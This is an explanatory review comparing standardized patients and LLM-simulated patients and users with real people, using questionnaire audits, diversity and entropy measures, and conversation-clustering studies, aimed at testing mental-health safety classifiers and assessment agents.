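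The review *Simulation Training in Psychiatry for Medical Education* separates authenticity from validity because a slightly caricatured performance that lacks a patient's ambivalent and conflicting features may convince a student, who has met few patients, and still be wrong. Suicidal patients may be especially hard to play. In *Standardized patients in psychiatry*, standardized patients got worse ratings for depression with suicidal tendencies than for the other disorders they played, although so few took part that one weak performer could have accounted for the difference.

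### How a role leaves things out

Most roles start from a typical case. The Potsdam training told the actors that authentic SPs present cases *more typically* than real patients do, which makes the cases easier for students to grasp. This is sensible, since students have to recognize ordinary depression before the unusual kinds. So the psychiatrists in Wündrich and colleagues' study noticed something that trainers may aim for. Kühne, Ay and colleagues (2018), in *Standardized Patients in Clinical Psychology and Psychotherapy*, reviewed 41 publications and found complaints about textbook-like scenarios and over- and underacting. Nineteen of the 41 were overviews or opinion pieces, so the review is better evidence of what practitioners worry about than of how often these problems occur.

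A simulated case also has to be solvable in the time available. One of the Potsdam roles is Frau Schwarz, a 19-year-old who finished school last year and now sits at home brooding. Her script contains a list of thoughts, such as that she will never achieve anything and that she doesn't want to be a burden to anyone, and instructions for the actor on how the conversation should go. At first she is certain that the thoughts are true. She struggles to answer when the therapist asks for evidence, and then, when prompted, is open to other ways of seeing things. A student can practise a technique on her in 20 minutes because she is scripted to respond to it. The script doesn't cover a client who listens to the therapist's alternative view and says she would still rather be dead.

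Scripts often fix the timing of a session as well. In *Demonstration videos of psychodynamic and systemic techniques in clinical psychology education*, students took part in a 14-minute simulation with six minutes of basic conversation, five of a specific technique, two of dealing with resistance to therapy and one of managing emotions. This was fair in that every student met some resistance, but no student had a client who resisted throughout.

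Trainers deliberately remove variation from simulated patients' behaviour, sometimes very thoroughly. In *Impact of medical specialists' locus of control on communication skills*, an actress played a woman receiving a breast cancer diagnosis. The researchers trained her to show the same behaviours and the same high level of emotion to every doctor.

An actor playing a suicidal patient also risks nothing by what they say, while a real patient who says the same words may set off a call to the family or a hospital stay. Nor does the actor hope to get better. Potts, Gupta and Daly (2026), in *Meeting a human, not a medical condition*, note continuing doubt about whether a genuine therapeutic alliance, the working bond between client and therapist, can form with an SP. Cox and Fritz (2022), in *What is in the toolkit (and what are the tools)?*, point out that simulated consultations can't capture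 the effect of a long relationship between doctor and patient. People disclose some things only after many sessions, and an SP usually has just one.

Exams also distort these encounters, because both sides know the encounter is being assessed. According to *Blurring the Line Between Standardized and Real Patients* (2025), assessment has turned them into performances. Bard and colleagues cite discourse studies in which clinicians in simulations sometimes exaggerated their empathy and explained what they were doing more than they otherwise would. The actor responds to that exaggerated behavior, so even a natural reaction may differ from what a patient would say in an ordinary appointment.

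### What clients keep from their therapists

Clients often lie to their therapists, including about suicidal thoughts. Blanchard and Farber, in *Lying in psychotherapy* (2016), surveyed 547 therapy clients, and 93% recalled having lied to their therapist. The most common lie, reported by 54%, was playing down how bad they felt. Thirty-one percent had lied about thoughts of suicide. The 31% is a share of all clients surveyed, including those who had never had such thoughts, so the share must be higher among those who had. But the survey asked whether clients had *ever* lied about each topic, so one lie in three years of otherwise frank conversation would count.

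The same researchers later asked 66 clients why they had hidden suicidal thoughts (*It is never okay to talk about suicide*, 2020). About 70% feared practical consequences outside therapy, above all being hospitalized against their will. Nearly half said they would be more honest if that threat were smaller. Many of these clients were deciding what to disclose based on what the listener would do next, which an actor has no reason to consider.

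People also conceal things outside therapy. *Disclosure of suicidal ideation and behaviours* (Hallford et al., 2023) pooled the available studies and estimated that about 46% of people with suicidal thoughts or behaviour had disclosed them. A classifier's developer would want to know how the rest write when they talk about something else, but a simulator built from accounts of people who did disclose can reveal little about that.

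Some of these fears may be weaker with a chatbot, because it can't admit anyone to hospital. But if a product responds to certain words by showing a helpline banner or bringing in a human reviewer, users also have a reason to avoid those words. One Ash user wrote about self-harm in shapes and colours instead.

Real clients also bring several problems at once. Ay-Bryson notes that patients commonly have more than one disorder and suggests that such patients may be harder to play, but the Potsdam study covered only depression. In a conversation, each problem can draw attention away from the others. Someone might write for half an hour about debt and a custody hearing, mention in passing that they've stopped taking their tablets, and go back to the hearing. A role written to test whether a student can assess suicide risk is unlikely to make the risk that hard to find, because most students would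 run out of time and fail.

Real clients also contradict themselves. A client can say on Monday that the thoughts have gone and on Tuesday that they never went away, and may have meant it both times. An examiner would attribute the same contradiction in an SP to a badly learned role, so trainers work to remove it. Kühne and colleagues found that publications often discussed this tension between authentic and consistent portrayal.

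Some clients also stop coming. *Premature Discontinuation in Adult Psychotherapy* (Swift and Greenberg, 2012) combined 669 studies of nearly 84,000 clients and found that about one in five dropped out of therapy early. An SP who left a few minutes into a session because the student was annoying would be behaving like some real clients, but would probably not be hired again.

### What people overstate when they pretend to be ill

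Psychologists who work for courts and insurers have studied pretence because they need to catch people who feign mental illness for gain. In a common experiment, healthy volunteers answer a questionnaire as if they had a disorder, and researchers compare their answers with those of patients who have it. *Detection of Feigned Mental Disorders* (Rogers et al., 2003) reviewed such studies of the MMPI-2, a personality questionnaire of 567 true-or-false statements.

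The volunteers tend to report too many symptoms and make them too severe. They choose the obvious ones commonly associated with madness or despair, and overlook the duller ones that patients complain about. They also claim symptoms that are rare even among psychiatric inpatients, or that seldom occur together. Test designers use these mistakes. One MMPI-2 scale consists of statements that few inpatients endorse, so a high score suggests that the person is guessing what illness looks like.

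A feigner makes up symptoms alone and wants to seem ill enough to get something, while an SP has a script, a trainer and no reason to exaggerate. But both work from an idea of the illness rather than experience of it, and their portrayals overlap. The psychiatrists in Wündrich and colleagues' study also saw cases that were too typical, symptoms that were too obvious and an absence of subtle signs. A clinician who writes the role can keep the number of symptoms realistic, but the role is less likely to include things that neither the clinician nor the actor thinks of as part of the illness.

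### What trained actors can do

SP trainers can reasonably reply to much of this that they left the variation out deliberately and can put it back. The 2009 conference abstract lists a suicidal, an uncooperative and an aggressive manic patient among its roles. Some of its SPs made the interview harder when a student had already done well, for example by becoming more aggressive. The actress with the cancer diagnosis also played a kind of avoidance, brushing aside what the illness meant for her and talking about her daughter's asthma.

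More detailed scripts also make performances more convincing. In a randomized study of 59 students playing a depressed patient, Ay-Bryson gave one group a fuller role description before their second performance and gave the other an unrelated text. Student raters scored the first group at 2.31 out of 3 for authenticity and the second at 1.49. Those with the fuller script spoke more slowly and quietly and held themselves differently. The scale still rewards typical behaviour, so the study does not show whether detail makes a group of performers more varied.

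Another approach is to let the actors react as themselves. In *Developing Simulated and Virtual Patients in Psychological Assessment*, the actors playing patients struggled to remember the details of their roles, and students asked about things the roles didn't cover. The team decided that the actors should invent what was missing and react naturally to the student, even when their reactions didn't quite fit the profile. This made the conversations feel more like real contact, but the team accepted that they were no longer strictly standardized.

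Actors can portray reluctance, but it is usually written into a script to be overcome. In the Dutch telephone study, the parent mentioned the child's fall if the call handler asked about a head injury, and an examiner can mark a candidate on a secret only if some question brings it out. Many of the clients in Blanchard and Farber's surveys had a secret that their therapist never uncovered. An actor could also deny having a secret for a full 50-minute session, but the session would be of little use for teaching or marking.

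### Behaviours to look for in a simulator

The comparisons above are direct evidence that simulated clients look more typical than real ones, and that clinicians' scores vary less across simulated clients than across real ones. The other behaviours in this list are based on what researchers know about real clients and on how trainers write roles. They are worth checking for in any simulator, whether an actor or a language model, though some simulators may produce them well.

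- Denial that lasts. Some users at risk should say no when asked directly about suicide, and keep saying no.
- Understatement. Users should sometimes describe a terrible week as "a bit rough", with nothing later in the conversation to correct it.
- Risk in passing. The worrying remark should sometimes be a small part of a conversation about money, a divorce or a sick dog.
- Contradiction. A user may take back a disclosure, or give two accounts that don't fit together, without explaining why.
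- Untypical symptoms. Some depressed users should be funny, irritable or busy, and lack the best-known signs.
- Several problems at once, including ones that have nothing to do with the diagnosis in the persona.
- Private wording. Users may avoid the usual terms for suicide or have their own.
- Resistance that doesn't soften. Good advice should sometimes fail, and the user should sometimes feel no better at the end.
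- Leaving. Some conversations should stop abruptly, including just after a disclosure or a question about safety.
- Differences between users. Ten people with the same diagnosis and severity should give ten noticeably different conversations.

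## Symptom profiles of LLM-simulated patients compared with real ones

*The Average Patient* (November 2026) compares real people's answers to clinical questionnaires with those of 17 language models playing patients, symptom by symptom. Earlier studies had not checked whether simulated patients with the same score differ from one another as much as real ones do. This is easier to measure with questionnaires than with a handful of chats because questionnaires turn symptoms into numbers. However, the study did not test how the models play patients in chats, and the models, which include GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are no longer the strongest available.

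### Same total, different symptoms

The main questionnaire was the PHQ-9, which doctors use to screen for depression. It asks how often each of nine symptoms has bothered the person over the past two weeks. "Not at all" scores 0, "several days" 1, "more than half the days" 2 and "nearly every day" 3, so totals run from 0 to 27. A total of 5–9 counts as mild depression, 10–14 as moderate, 15–19 as moderately severe and 20 or more as severe.

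Very different people can have the same total. Both of these invented patients score 16:

| Symptom | Ruth | Owen |
|---|---|---|
| Little interest or pleasure | 2 | 3 |
| Low mood | 2 | 3 |
| Sleep problems | 2 | 0 |
| Tiredness | 2 | 1 |
| Appetite problems | 2 | 0 |
| Feeling like a failure | 2 | 3 |
| Poor concentration | 2 | 3 |
| Slowed down or restless | 1 | 0 |
| Thoughts of death or self-harm | 1 | 3 |
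| **Total** | **16** | **16** |

Ruth has some of everything. Owen sleeps and eats normally but thinks about death or self-harm nearly every day. Adding up the differences between them, row by row, gives 12 points. The researchers took the average of this sum over pairs of people with the same total as their measure of diversity:

diversity at total *t* = average of |*x*₁ − *y*₁| + … + |*x*₉ − *y*₉|,

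where *x* and *y* are the answers of two respondents who both score *t*.

The researchers compared each simulated patient only with real people who had exactly the same PHQ-9 total, because a group of severely depressed simulated patients would answer "not at all" less often than the general public even if the simulation were perfect. Any remaining difference came from how the points were distributed across the questions. Most of the real PHQ-9 answers came from 41,714 adults in NHANES, a US government health survey.

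### What the 17 models answered

Each model filled in the form 50 times at each of four severities, using a one-line persona such as a person living with moderately severe depression. It then repeated the task after a warning that such forms contain checks for exaggeration.

The models rarely simulated patients who had some symptoms but not others. At total scores from 15 to 24, at least 99% of every model's responses reported all of the first eight symptoms, compared with 47–62% of real people with the same totals. "Not at all" made up at most 4.5% of any model's answers but 10–15% of people's. Two responses from the same model differed by 0.8 to 2.4 points on average, while two real people differed by 7 or 8.

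The researchers repeated the comparison with questionnaires on anxiety, general distress, trauma, obsessions, physical complaints and eating disorders. Wherever there was enough data to measure variation, real people varied 1.5 to 11 times more than the models. One sample was 2,359 older people in rural China who were entering a depression trial. They were even less likely to report all nine PHQ-9 symptoms than US survey respondents with the same total scores (2.5% against 5.0%), so the contrast with the models doesn't come from using the general public instead of patients.

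The symptoms the models left out were the unusual ones. On the questionnaire about physical complaints, the models reported fainting spells in 21% of responses, compared with 76% for real people with the same total scores. A set of simulated patients can therefore have too many symptoms overall and still lack some that real patients have.

The links between symptoms were also unrealistic. Among real people with the same total score, those who sleep badly tend to be tired as well, but this link was weaker in all 17 models. The researchers added random changes to the models' answers until they varied as much as real ones. This made the links between symptoms even less realistic, so developers can't fix a simulator just by making it more random.

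### The information budget

A simulated patient's answers can vary because the developer changes the persona or because the model gives different answers for the same persona on another run. *The Average Patient* adds these two sources of variation to get an upper limit, which it calls an information budget, on how much simulated patients can differ.

The unit is the bit, the amount of uncertainty in a fair coin toss. A model that picked among the PHQ-9's four answers at random would have 2 bits of uncertainty per item, and one that always gave the same answer would have none. For an item whose answers have probabilities *p*, the formula is

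entropy = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*.

If a model answers "more than half the days" nine times in ten and "nearly every day" otherwise, the entropy is about 0.47 bits.

For a single persona, the models averaged between 0.29 and 0.73 bits per item. Real people with the same totals averaged between 1.15 and 1.51. The uncertainty in the whole form can't exceed the sum of its nine items, and *n* bits correspond to 2ⁿ equally likely patterns:

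| | Bits per item | Bits for nine items | Effective answer patterns, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least varied model | 0.29 | 2.6 | about 6 |
| Most varied model | 0.73 | 6.6 | about 97 |
| Real people, lowest estimate | 1.15 | 10.4 | about 1,300 |
| Real people, highest estimate | 1.51 | 13.6 | about 12,500 |

The least varied model has an effective number of six forms. It may produce more than six different ones, but a few are so common that the next form is as easy to guess as if there were only six, all equally likely. Two runs of the same persona would match on all nine answers at least one time in six. These estimates are rough because they come from samples of 50 forms, and entropy estimates from samples that small tend to be too low.

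Changing the persona raises the limit:

entropy of all answers ≤ entropy of the personas + sum of the nine item entropies.

Specifying one of four severities in the persona adds at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits, which multiplies the number of symptom patterns by at most four, to about 24 for the least varied model. Running those four personas a hundred thousand times would not raise that limit.

More detailed personas could in principle keep simulated clients from answering alike. A set of 400 different client descriptions carries up to log₂ 400 ≈ 8.6 bits, enough for every client to answer differently. But a model can ignore most of what a persona contains, so answers may vary less than this maximum allows.

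### The average-patient hypothesis

The researchers suggest that these results arise because a model, given a condition and a severity, answers each question at the level typical of both. All nine symptoms on the PHQ-9 are core symptoms of depression, so the typical answer to every question would be 1 for mild depression, 2 for moderate and 3 for severe. This would produce little variation and hardly any absent symptoms, and it also predicts the totals.

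| Severity in the persona | PHQ-9 band | Total if every answer is typical | Models' median total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 5–9 | 9 | 12 |
| Moderate | 10–14 | 18 | 17 |
| Moderately severe | 15–19 | no single level | 21 |
| Severe | 20–27 | 27 | 25 |

The problem is clearest in the moderate row. Someone who has all nine symptoms more than half the time scores 18, which is above the moderate range. A real person with a total of 12 must have some symptoms only occasionally or not at all, but the models rarely leave out a symptom.

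To test the hypothesis more directly, the researchers asked ten of the models about one symptom at a time and recorded the probability of each answer. The most likely answer matched the stated severity for 63–85% of items, compared with 48–56% for real people.

The hypothesis doesn't explain everything. It predicts a median of 9 for mild depression, but the models' median was 12. The models may have treated "mild depression" as a diagnosis, which doctors usually consider only when the total score is 10 or higher. However, two models also scored above the mild range at least 94% of the time when the persona described only a mild effect on daily life and didn't mention depression.

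### Other questionnaire audits

In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) had a known score for each individual patient, which *The Average Patient* lacked. They removed the questionnaire scores from five published case reports of women with eating disorders and had six models play the patients. Scores on the questionnaire range from 0 to 6. For the most severe case, every model came within half a point of the patient's real score of 5.25. For the mildest case, the models scored between 4.08 and 5.37, while the patient's real score was 2.64.

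The inflation came mainly from questions about body image. All the models gave nearly the highest answers on weight and shape, whichever woman they were playing, though their answers about dieting differed between cases. When four of the models played a healthy person instead, they scored close to zero. Haase and colleagues conclude that the models can play severe illness but have a "missing middle" where moderate illness should be. With only five patients, and one questionnaire score for each, it's hard to know how general this is. The study also didn't include actors playing the same cases, who might have exaggerated too.

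In *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, Keough (2026) asked four inexpensive models for the statistically likely answers to the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without the question about suicidal thoughts. The prompts described people by race, gender identity, income and relationship status, but didn't name an illness or a severity. Across 28,800 responses, the scores were 2.8 to 5.5 points too high in every group with a real benchmark. Excluding transgender personas, about 18% of the simulated people reached the usual threshold for treatment, compared with 7.5% of US adults.

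Some of that gap comes from the choice of benchmark. It is about a point smaller when measured against more recent survey data, and roughly half as large when measured against primary-care patients.

The simulated population was more ill on average than the real one, but it included almost no severely ill people. In the survey, 77% of adults scored 4 or below, and about one in 170 scored 20 or more. More than half of the simulated responses scored between 5 and 9. None of the 14,400 responses for cisgender personas reached 20, and the 16 responses that did were all for transgender personas. A developer who generated users this way would get mostly people with mild symptoms and would have to request severe cases separately.

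Individual cases still looked plausible. A diagnosis of depression requires low mood or loss of interest, and about 97% of the simulated patients with high scores had at least one.

Keough also found that a third of simulated patients moved to a different severity band when the same prompt was run again. Total scores from the two runs differed by less than 2 points on average, but a small change can move a score of 9 into the next band. These shifts are compatible with the finding that models repeat themselves.

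Shen and Han (2026) gave severity personas to four open-weight models in *The Reliability Illusion in Synthetic Patients*. According to *The Average Patient*, the models' answers were highly consistent within each form, which psychologists normally take as a sign that a questionnaire is working well. But on most PHQ-9 items, a model and a person with the same total score tended to score differently. Consistency within a form is a poor test of a simulator, because a simulated patient that gave the same answer to every item would be perfectly consistent.

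Keough found that the models' answers clustered in the middle of the scale, while Haase and colleagues found many at the top. Both results are consistent with a model giving the typical answer for whatever the prompt names, since intense worry about weight is typical of an eating disorder and mild symptoms are a reasonable guess for a stranger. The audits agree that each completed form can look sensible even when the answers are wrong as a group. These studies aren't fully independent, because three used NHANES and some tested the same models.

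### Comparison with people who feigned an injury

Perhaps any imitation of an illness would look like this, even one by a person. To check, the researchers used a public dataset in which university students rated 20 symptoms of post-traumatic stress. It included 69 students who had been injured, physically or psychologically, 46 uninjured students who answered honestly, and 39 uninjured students who were told to fake an injury to get a tuition discount.

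Students who faked an injury for money answered "not at all" 0.90 times as often as injured students with the same totals (95% interval 0.75 to 1.03). When the 17 models played students who really had been injured, none had a ratio above 0.37. By this measure, the faking students' answers were more realistic than any model's.

The fakers' totals were also no higher than those of the injured students, although volunteers in many feigning studies exaggerate their symptoms. When the researchers told the models to fake an injury, 15 of the 17 produced higher totals.

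This is one study with 39 fakers, and its comparison with the models has less data behind it than it appears to. The researchers matched each simulated response to an injured student with the nearest total score, and each model's 60 responses were matched to only 14 to 24 of the 69 injured students. A classifier could not tell the fakers from the injured students, but with so few people it could easily have missed a real difference. The gap between 0.90 and 0.37 is still large enough to take seriously, at least for this questionnaire.

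### Simulated interviews

Patients who fill in forms similarly might still talk differently, so the researchers also interviewed the simulated patients. The interview script had one question for each PHQ-9 symptom, such as how the patient's energy had been during the day, and the patient replied in one to three sentences. Another language model then rated the symptoms from the transcript.

Seven models each simulated patients in 80 interviews, using personas that specified only a severity level. The rater found all eight symptoms other than suicidal thoughts in at least 97.5% of each model's interviews, compared with 49–85% of real people with the same total scores.

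Developers use simulated patients like these to test assessment agents, which are AI systems that interview someone and report their symptoms and severity. The researchers tested their own interviewer and rater as such an agent on two groups of simulated patients. Patients in the first group were given only their severity, while each patient in the second was given a real survey respondent's nine answers as private background.

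A useless agent that reported every symptom for every patient would be right about 81% of the time in the second group, where 18.8% of the eight symptoms were absent. The actual agent was right 96–98% of the time. In the first group almost no symptoms were absent, so the test couldn't distinguish the two agents.

The agent's accuracy in judging severity also depended on the type of patient. It put 42–61% of the patients with real profiles in the correct severity band, but only 20–26% of those who had been told how severe their depression was. It overestimated the severity of nearly everyone told they were mildly, moderately or moderately severely depressed. A quarter of the patients had been told they were severely depressed, so an agent that answered "severe" every time would have scored 25%.

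This came mainly from the simulated patients, who described more illness than their labels stated. The agent mostly rated what they described. Five graduate students who read 64 of the transcripts got similar results, placing 35% of the patients told a severity and 56% of those given a real profile in the correct severity band. A developer who saw only the score might spend weeks improving the agent instead of fixing the test patients.

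When the persona specified moderate depression or worse, 95–100% of the simulated patients also disclosed thoughts of being better off dead. In the survey, only about 42% of people with total scores of 15 to 24 reported any such thoughts. A classifier trained on the simulated patients would get very few examples of people who are badly depressed but not suicidal, although such people are common in real life.

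For one model, Llama 3.3, the cloud platform's content filter deleted the answer to the suicide question in 79% of these interviews. In tests, the filter blocked denials that repeated the question's wording and let through those that didn't. A filter like this could remove safe examples from a training set while the developer thinks it is removing dangerous ones.

### Better prompts, published personas and larger models

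A fair objection to much of this evidence is that running one persona 50 times is a bit like asking one patient 50 times, so the answers should vary less than those of 50 different patients. Keough withdrew an earlier claim that simulated patients vary too little, and the current version explains that repeated runs of one persona can't support a comparison with the variation among real patients.

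The objection is weaker for a persona like "a person living with moderate depression", which fits millions of people. But the better reply is to give the model different patients, which the researchers did using two published sets of personas. For *TalkDep*, Wang, Perez and colleagues (2025) worked with clinicians to create 12 detailed personas of depressed patients, each with a life history, a way of speaking and four key symptoms. CACTUS, a counselling dataset by Lee and colleagues (2024), supplied intake forms for 400 clients.

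The table gives median results for seven models, with the diversity of real people at the same totals set to 100%.

| What the model received | Diversity | "Not at all" answers |
|---|---|---|
| One-line severity persona | 16% | 0.0% |
| The same, plus a reminder that people differ | 29% | 0.1% |
| The same, plus a biography | 23% | 0.0% |
| A target total instead of a severity | 35% | 0.2% |
| Five real answer sheets as examples | 48% | 0.5% |
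| TalkDep personas | 41% | 0.0% |
| CACTUS intake forms | 39% | 1.1% |
| Real people | 100% | 9.9% |

Simulating different patients increased the diversity of symptom profiles, but it stayed below half of that among real patients. Reminding the models that most people lack some of the symptoms, and telling them to answer "as one specific person, not as an average", hardly changed how often they answered "not at all".

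The biographies gave a name, age, job and source of stress, but almost none of that information affected the symptoms. Haase and colleagues found similar results for their simulated eating-disorder patients, where the amount of detail in the prompt explained 1% of the variation in scores. A developer can therefore write many different biographies and still get patients with nearly the same symptoms.

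The choice of persona had a much bigger effect on suicidal thoughts. At totals of 15 to 24, these appeared in 84–100% of the seven models' responses with the one-line persona, 32–72% with Wang and colleagues' personas and 0–20% with the CACTUS forms. Two developers who thought they were simulating the same level of depression could therefore produce one data set in which nearly all patients report suicidal thoughts and another in which almost none do.

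Larger models didn't reliably simulate more varied patients. In the GPT-4.1 family, diversity fell from 2.3 points in the smallest model to 0.9 in the largest, although GPT-4o's patients varied a little more than GPT-4o-mini's. Across 52 combinations of model and prompt, none exceeded 57% of the diversity found in real patients.

Letting a model reason before answering corrected most of the total scores in three of the four models tested this way (all but Gemini 2.5 Flash), but it didn't correct the symptoms. GPT-5-mini put 52% of its totals in the stated band without reasoning and at least 98% with it. Even with reasoning, though, it reported all nine symptoms in about 90% of responses with totals of 15 to 24, a problem that checking only the totals would miss.

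### Using real symptom profiles

The most effective remedy was to give the model real symptom profiles instead of asking it to make up the symptoms. For each interview, the model received one survey respondent's nine answers to put into words, with an instruction never to recite them as a list. These interviews had half to two thirds of the diversity of the profiles they were based on, far more than the interviews that started from a severity level. The simulated patients also lacked some symptoms, which made it possible to tell the good agent from the useless one.

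The simulated patients still seemed to exaggerate mild symptoms, making occasional problems sound constant. When a profile listed a symptom on "several days", the human readers rated it higher 75% of the time and the model rater 91%, though the raters themselves account for part of the difference.

This remedy is easy for a developer to adopt. Nine numbers from an anonymous public survey raise far fewer privacy problems than a transcript of someone's crisis. If those numbers are unavailable, a statistical model fitted to survey data can generate new profiles. The researchers found that these profiles vary as much as real ones but lose some of the pattern of which symptoms occur together.

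A symptom profile doesn't include what a person is willing to admit, however. Of the 80 real profiles, 25 included thoughts of death or self-harm. For each of the four models whose answers the filter left intact, the rater found such thoughts in exactly the 25 patients simulated from those profiles. All of them disclosed the thoughts when asked, unlike many real therapy clients. The prompt contained no instruction to hide anything, so a developer who wants some simulated patients to deny such thoughts has to add one.

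## Conversational behaviour of LLM-simulated users compared with real ones

A safety classifier's only input is what users write, so how simulated users talk matters as well as which symptoms they have. Several 2026 studies compared simulated users' conversations with those of real chatbot users asking for code or writing, paid volunteers playing customers, and actors or crowdworkers playing patients. None used conversations with real patients or people in crisis, so they provide only indirect evidence about crises.

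### Sorting users by behaviour

Mehri and colleagues aimed to compare whole groups of users instead of single messages. Their human data came from WildChat, a public collection of a million real conversations with ChatGPT. They used 5,000 conversations in which the user wanted working code and 5,000 in which the user wanted a piece of writing.

Each real conversation came with a short summary of the user's goal, written by GPT-4o. The researchers gave this goal to a simulator, which then played the user in a new conversation with an AI assistant. They told the simulator that users make typos and are lazy about typing, and instructed it to spread its information over several messages and send a stop signal once it had reached the goal.

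The comparison has four steps:

1. Describe. A language model describes how the user behaved in each conversation. It covers how they make requests, respond to the assistant, give background and express themselves, and it labels what each message does, such as thanking or rejecting. It must leave out the topic, so two people who make curt demands about different programs get similar descriptions.
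2. Embed. An embedding model turns each description into a list of 1,024 numbers, with similar descriptions getting similar lists.
3. Cluster. An algorithm called k-means sorts the real and simulated conversations together into 500 groups. It starts with 500 centre points, assigns each conversation to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until the groups settle. Each group, or cluster, then represents one way of behaving.
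4. Compare. The researchers calculate what share of the real users and what share of the simulated users fall into each cluster, and measure how far apart the two sets of shares are.

Fifteen graduate students tested whether the clusters were meaningful by looking at sets of three descriptions, two from the same cluster and one from another. They picked the odd one out 86.7% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

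### Measuring missed and invented behaviour

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, comes in two versions, which can measure missing and invented behaviour separately. If *P*(*c*) is the share of real users in cluster *c* and *Q*(*c*) is the share of simulated users,

forward KL = Σ *P*(*c*) ln [*P*(*c*) / *Q*(*c*)]

backward KL = Σ *Q*(*c*) ln [*Q*(*c*) / *P*(*c*)].

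Forward KL gives the most weight to what real users often do, so it penalizes simulated users for leaving that behaviour out. Backward KL weights behaviour by how often simulated users show it instead, which penalizes behaviour they invent.

Here is an invented example with three clusters and two simulators:

| | Real users | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terse commands | 60% | 5% | 30% |
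| Detailed requests | 35% | 90% | 20% |
| Thanks and enthusiasm | 5% | 5% | 50% |
| **Forward KL** | | 1.16 | 0.50 |
| **Backward KL** | | 0.73 | 0.83 |

For simulator A, forward KL is

0.60 × ln(0.60/0.05) + 0.35 × ln(0.35/0.90) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.05) = 1.49 − 0.33 + 0 = 1.16.

Almost all of the penalty comes from the terse users, whom simulator A hardly ever produces. Simulator B produces half as many terse users as it should, which costs it less. But it has ten times too many enthusiastic ones, and they account for its higher backward KL:

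0.30 × ln(0.30/0.60) + 0.20 × ln(0.20/0.35) + 0.50 × ln(0.50/0.05) = −0.21 − 0.11 + 1.15 = 0.83.

If simulator A had produced no terse users at all, its forward KL would be infinite. To prevent this, Mehri and colleagues add a small amount to every cluster before they calculate KL, which means that their KL figures aren't on the same scale as the ones in this example. Their third measure, Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, avoids the problem by comparing each group with the average of the two, *M* = (*P* + *Q*)/2:

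JS = ½ KL(*P* ‖ *M*) + ½ KL(*Q* ‖ *M*).

JS is 0 when the two groups behave identically and ln 2, or about 0.69, when they have no cluster in common. Simulator A scores 0.20 and simulator B scores 0.14.

### How 24 simulators compared with real users

Mehri and colleagues also compared real users with each other, because even two groups of real people never match exactly. They paired each conversation with one in which a different person had a similar goal. The table gives the JS divergence for this baseline and for some of the 24 simulators.

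| Compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.613 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.469 | 0.615 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.608 | 0.660 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest divergence of any simulator on coding, but its divergence was still almost nine times the baseline. Every general-purpose model did much worse on writing. A simple classifier given only the embedded descriptions distinguished real users from simulated ones with 91% to 99.6% accuracy, depending on the simulator and task.

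These differences are easy to miss in the raw text. When the researchers embedded the coding conversations themselves instead of the descriptions, GPT-5.4's divergence fell from 0.248 to 0.054, not far above the baseline. Conversations about the same program share a lot of vocabulary whoever is asking, which hides differences in behaviour.

The simulators matched real users' requests more closely than their communication style. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on coding, the divergence was 0.126 for requests, 0.202 for background information and 0.550 for communication style.

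To find out which behaviours distinguished real users from simulated ones, the researchers identified the words that separated descriptions of mostly real clusters from those of mostly simulated clusters. They report this analysis only for Gemini 3.1 Pro on coding. The model failed to reproduce terse messages, authoritative commands and purely transactional exchanges, and it added thanks, greetings, friendliness and enthusiasm. It reproduced some less agreeable behaviour, including rejecting a proposed solution and pointing out mistakes.

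Some words on the two lists may reflect how conversations end. The missed list includes "did respond" and "response lack", which probably come from descriptions of real users who did not respond, since the analysis removed common words such as "not". The invented list includes "direct termination", which could come from the stop signal. Real users don't announce that they have reached their goal, and many presumably leave once they have their answer.

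All of this evidence comes from people who wanted code or text. Someone in distress may have more reason to greet the chatbot, thank it and write at length, so a simulator's friendliness could be less unrealistic in a crisis conversation. WildChat's users also probably include unusually many developers, because its chatbot was hosted on a site for AI programmers.

The measured gap may also be partly due to the use of different assistants. Real users talked to ChatGPT and simulated users to a newer model, Qwen3.5, and people adjust their behaviour to the assistant they are talking to. The comparison between real users doesn't correct for this, because all of them talked to ChatGPT.

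### Simulated customers

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared real and simulated users talking to the same AI agent. They recruited 451 people in the United States to take over the user's role in τ-bench, a test in which the agent handles requests to airlines and shops. Each person played a customer with a written task, such as booking a one-way flight to Seattle. The researchers then gave the same 165 tasks to 31 simulators.

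The people wrote much less than GPT-4o. Of their messages, 29.0% were three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's, and 15.3% included a polite word such as "please" or "thanks", compared with 49.0%. In one task, a customer wanted to return an air purifier, and the agent asked for a name and ZIP code. The person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o gave the same information in full sentences and explained that it unfortunately didn't remember the order number. The person took eight turns to finish the task, and GPT-4o took three.

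Simulators were also more accommodating when something went wrong. When the agent opened the wrong reservation, one person just repeated that it was the wrong one. GPT-4o, simulating the user, apologized, asked for help and suggested going ahead with another change in the meantime. It proposed an alternative in 19.1% of its messages, compared with 8.4% for people. These percentages come from matching words and phrases across whole conversations, so they include messages unrelated to the agent's mistakes.

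Zhou and colleagues combine their measurements into a User-Sim Index from 0 to 100:

index = (style + information + clarification + reaction to errors + ratings + outcomes) / 6.

The first four parts cover how users write, how much they reveal at once, how they ask for or express clarity, and how they respond when things go wrong. "Ratings" is how closely the simulator's opinion of the agent matches people's, and "outcomes" is how closely the agent's success rate with the simulator matches its success rate with people. For each behaviour, the score is

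100 × 2 × (smaller value) / (sum of both values).

GPT-4o's politeness would therefore score 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (15.3 + 49.0), or about 48, and its share of short messages would score about 7.

Groups of people scored 92.7 on the index when compared with one another. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, and newer or more capable models often did worse than older ones. The index compares averages, so it doesn't measure variety. A simulator that made every customer moderately polite could score as well as one with a realistic mix of rude and effusive customers.

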